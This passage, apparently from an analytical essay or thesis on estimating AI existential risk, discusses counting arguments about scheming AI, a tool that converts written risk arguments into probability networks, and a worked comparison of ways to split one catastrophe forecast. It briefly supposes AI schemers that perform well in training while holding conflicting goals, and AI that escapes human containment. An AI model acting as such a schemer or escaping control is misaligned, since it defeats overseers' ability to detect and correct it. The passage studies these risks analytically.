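*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute with a nineteenth-century puzzle, Bertrand's paradox. In the puzzle, a triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a straight line is drawn across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is undefined until someone specifies how the line is chosen. Choosing its two endpoints at random gives 1/3, choosing its distance from the centre at random gives 1/2,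 and choosing its midpoint at random gives 1/4.

A commenter objected that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space of goals. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and answered with an example from biology. Hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs repeatedly because they were useful. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges likewise compares the case for inevitable doom to creationists' calculations that a working protein could never arise by chance. Evolution modifies proteins that already work, and developers similarly modify existing AI systems, using data that humans wrote.

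These comparisons show that the size of a space is a poor guide to where a search will end up, but not that the search for safe AI will end well. Natural selection favoured legs, and developers have a strong commercial reason to produce networks that can add. But a successful schemer, by definition, also does well in training, so the pressure that removes memorisers might not remove schemers. Anyone who infers that schemers are rare because memorisers are rare needs to name a feature of training that works against both. Belrose and Pope suggest a few that experiments can test, such as a bias toward functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little. The 0.1% estimate depends on these claims, not on the failure of the counting argument.

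### From prose to a network

The AMTAIR project uses language models to convert written arguments about AI risk into probability networks, in which arrows connect each claim to the claims that influence it. *AMTAIR*, a chapter of the same thesis, describes two stages. A model first extracts the structure (which claims influence which) and then looks for the probabilities. People can correct the structure before any numbers go in, which is sensible because omitting a cause and misjudging a probability are different mistakes.

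A network has an advantage over a chain of steps because building a network requires probabilities for the cases in which a claim is false. In one illustration, the risk of catastrophe is 65% if AI systems seek power, 0.1% if they don't, and 10% overall. These figures imply that the chance of power-seeking is about 15%, and one can ask whether the writer would accept that. But a network requires more judgments. A claim with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the eight combinations of causes.

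Few writers supply that many numbers, so the program has to supply the rest. From a remark that "we usually don't run the sprinkler" in the rain, it infers a probability of about 1% that the sprinkler is on when it rains, though many readers would guess 10% or 20%. For missing values it uses a maximum-entropy rule, which assigns 50% to a yes-or-no claim when nothing else is known about it. This is the principle of indifference again, and it makes the total for a chain with no stated probabilities depend only on the number of steps.

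Tools that convert a written argument into a network can also extract slightly different networks from the same text on different runs, even on the setting meant to remove randomness. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* restates Carlsmith's argument, by way of an earlier modelling project, as six premises with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. These multiply to 6.4%, though the chapter gives his total of 5%, and the six omit his second premise, which was about the incentives to build the AI systems he describes. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone could fully automate such conversions, because a safety argument doesn't record how its parts depend on one another, so drawing the network takes "a creative act". Differences between runs may be as large as the difference between two writers, so comparing writers with these tools requires several runs on each text.

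### Comparing divisions of one claim

The surest way to find out whether a division has distorted an estimate is to divide the argument in several ways and see where the resulting estimates differ. For example, a forecaster could do this when estimating the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

The forecaster writes down a direct estimate of 10% before dividing the argument. People who already know their total tend to adjust their estimates of the parts toward it, as Carlsmith may have done with his three-premise version.

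The next division is by causal stage. The forecaster estimates an 80% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, a 30% chance that it then has goals that conflict with ours, and a 25% chance that people then fail to contain it. Multiplying these gives 6%. The forecaster adds 1% for catastrophes without conflicting goals, for a total of 7%.

Dividing the risk by type of failure gives a different estimate. The forecaster puts takeover by AI with conflicting goals at 6%, people using obedient AI to do something irreversible at 5%, a gradual and permanent handover of human institutions at 3%, and everything else at 1%. Each future counts once, under whichever failure comes first, so the probabilities add up to 15%.

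Finally, the forecaster divides survival into four cases. AI may never become powerful enough (20%). It may become powerful enough, but without its goals conflicting with ours or anything else going wrong (50%). Its goals may conflict with ours, but people contain it (16%). Or its goals may conflict and people fail to contain it, but humanity survives in some other way, perhaps because rival AI systems hold one another back (2%). These add up to an 88% chance of survival, which leaves a 12% risk.

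So one person has given estimates of 10%, 7%, 15% and 12%. To find where these estimates differ, we can sort all the futures into groups common to every division, then work out how much each group contributes to the probability of catastrophe under each division.

| Group of futures | Share of all futures | By stage | By type of failure | By cause of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI never powerful enough | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
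| Powerful, with conflicting goals | 24% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Powerful, without conflicting goals | 56% | 1% | 9% | 6% |
| Total | 100% | 7% | 15% | 12% |

The whole gap is in the third row. Dividing each entry there by 56% gives the forecaster's probability of a catastrophe if AI becomes powerful and its goals don't conflict with ours. The forecaster has given three different answers to this one question, about 2%, 16% and 11%.

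The forecaster added the 2% as an afterthought at the end of a chain, and people assign too little probability to such entries, as the students did with "all other problems" in the fault tree. The 16% came from three separate guesses, each of which may have been slightly too high. The forecaster can set both estimates aside and study the question directly, perhaps by looking at how often people with a decisive advantage have used it to take permanent control. If the answer is 8%, the third row becomes 4.5% and the total becomes 10.5%.

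Averaging the four original totals would have given almost the same result, 11%, but the forecaster would still have had three incompatible opinions about obedient AI and would not have known what to read next.

The second row still needs checking, because all three divisions relied on the same beliefs about containment, and if those are wrong, all three estimates are wrong. Dividing by actor can help. Suppose the forecaster had been picturing one developer, with a 15% chance of losing control of such a system, and now realises that there would be five. If the five would fail independently, the chance that at least one loses control is 56%, and the row rises from 6% to 13%. If they would all fail or all succeed, the chance is 15%, and the row falls to 3.6%. The forecaster's 25% lies between the two, so it may be about right, but that depends on how similar the developers' systems and safeguards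 are, which was not considered in the earlier divisions.
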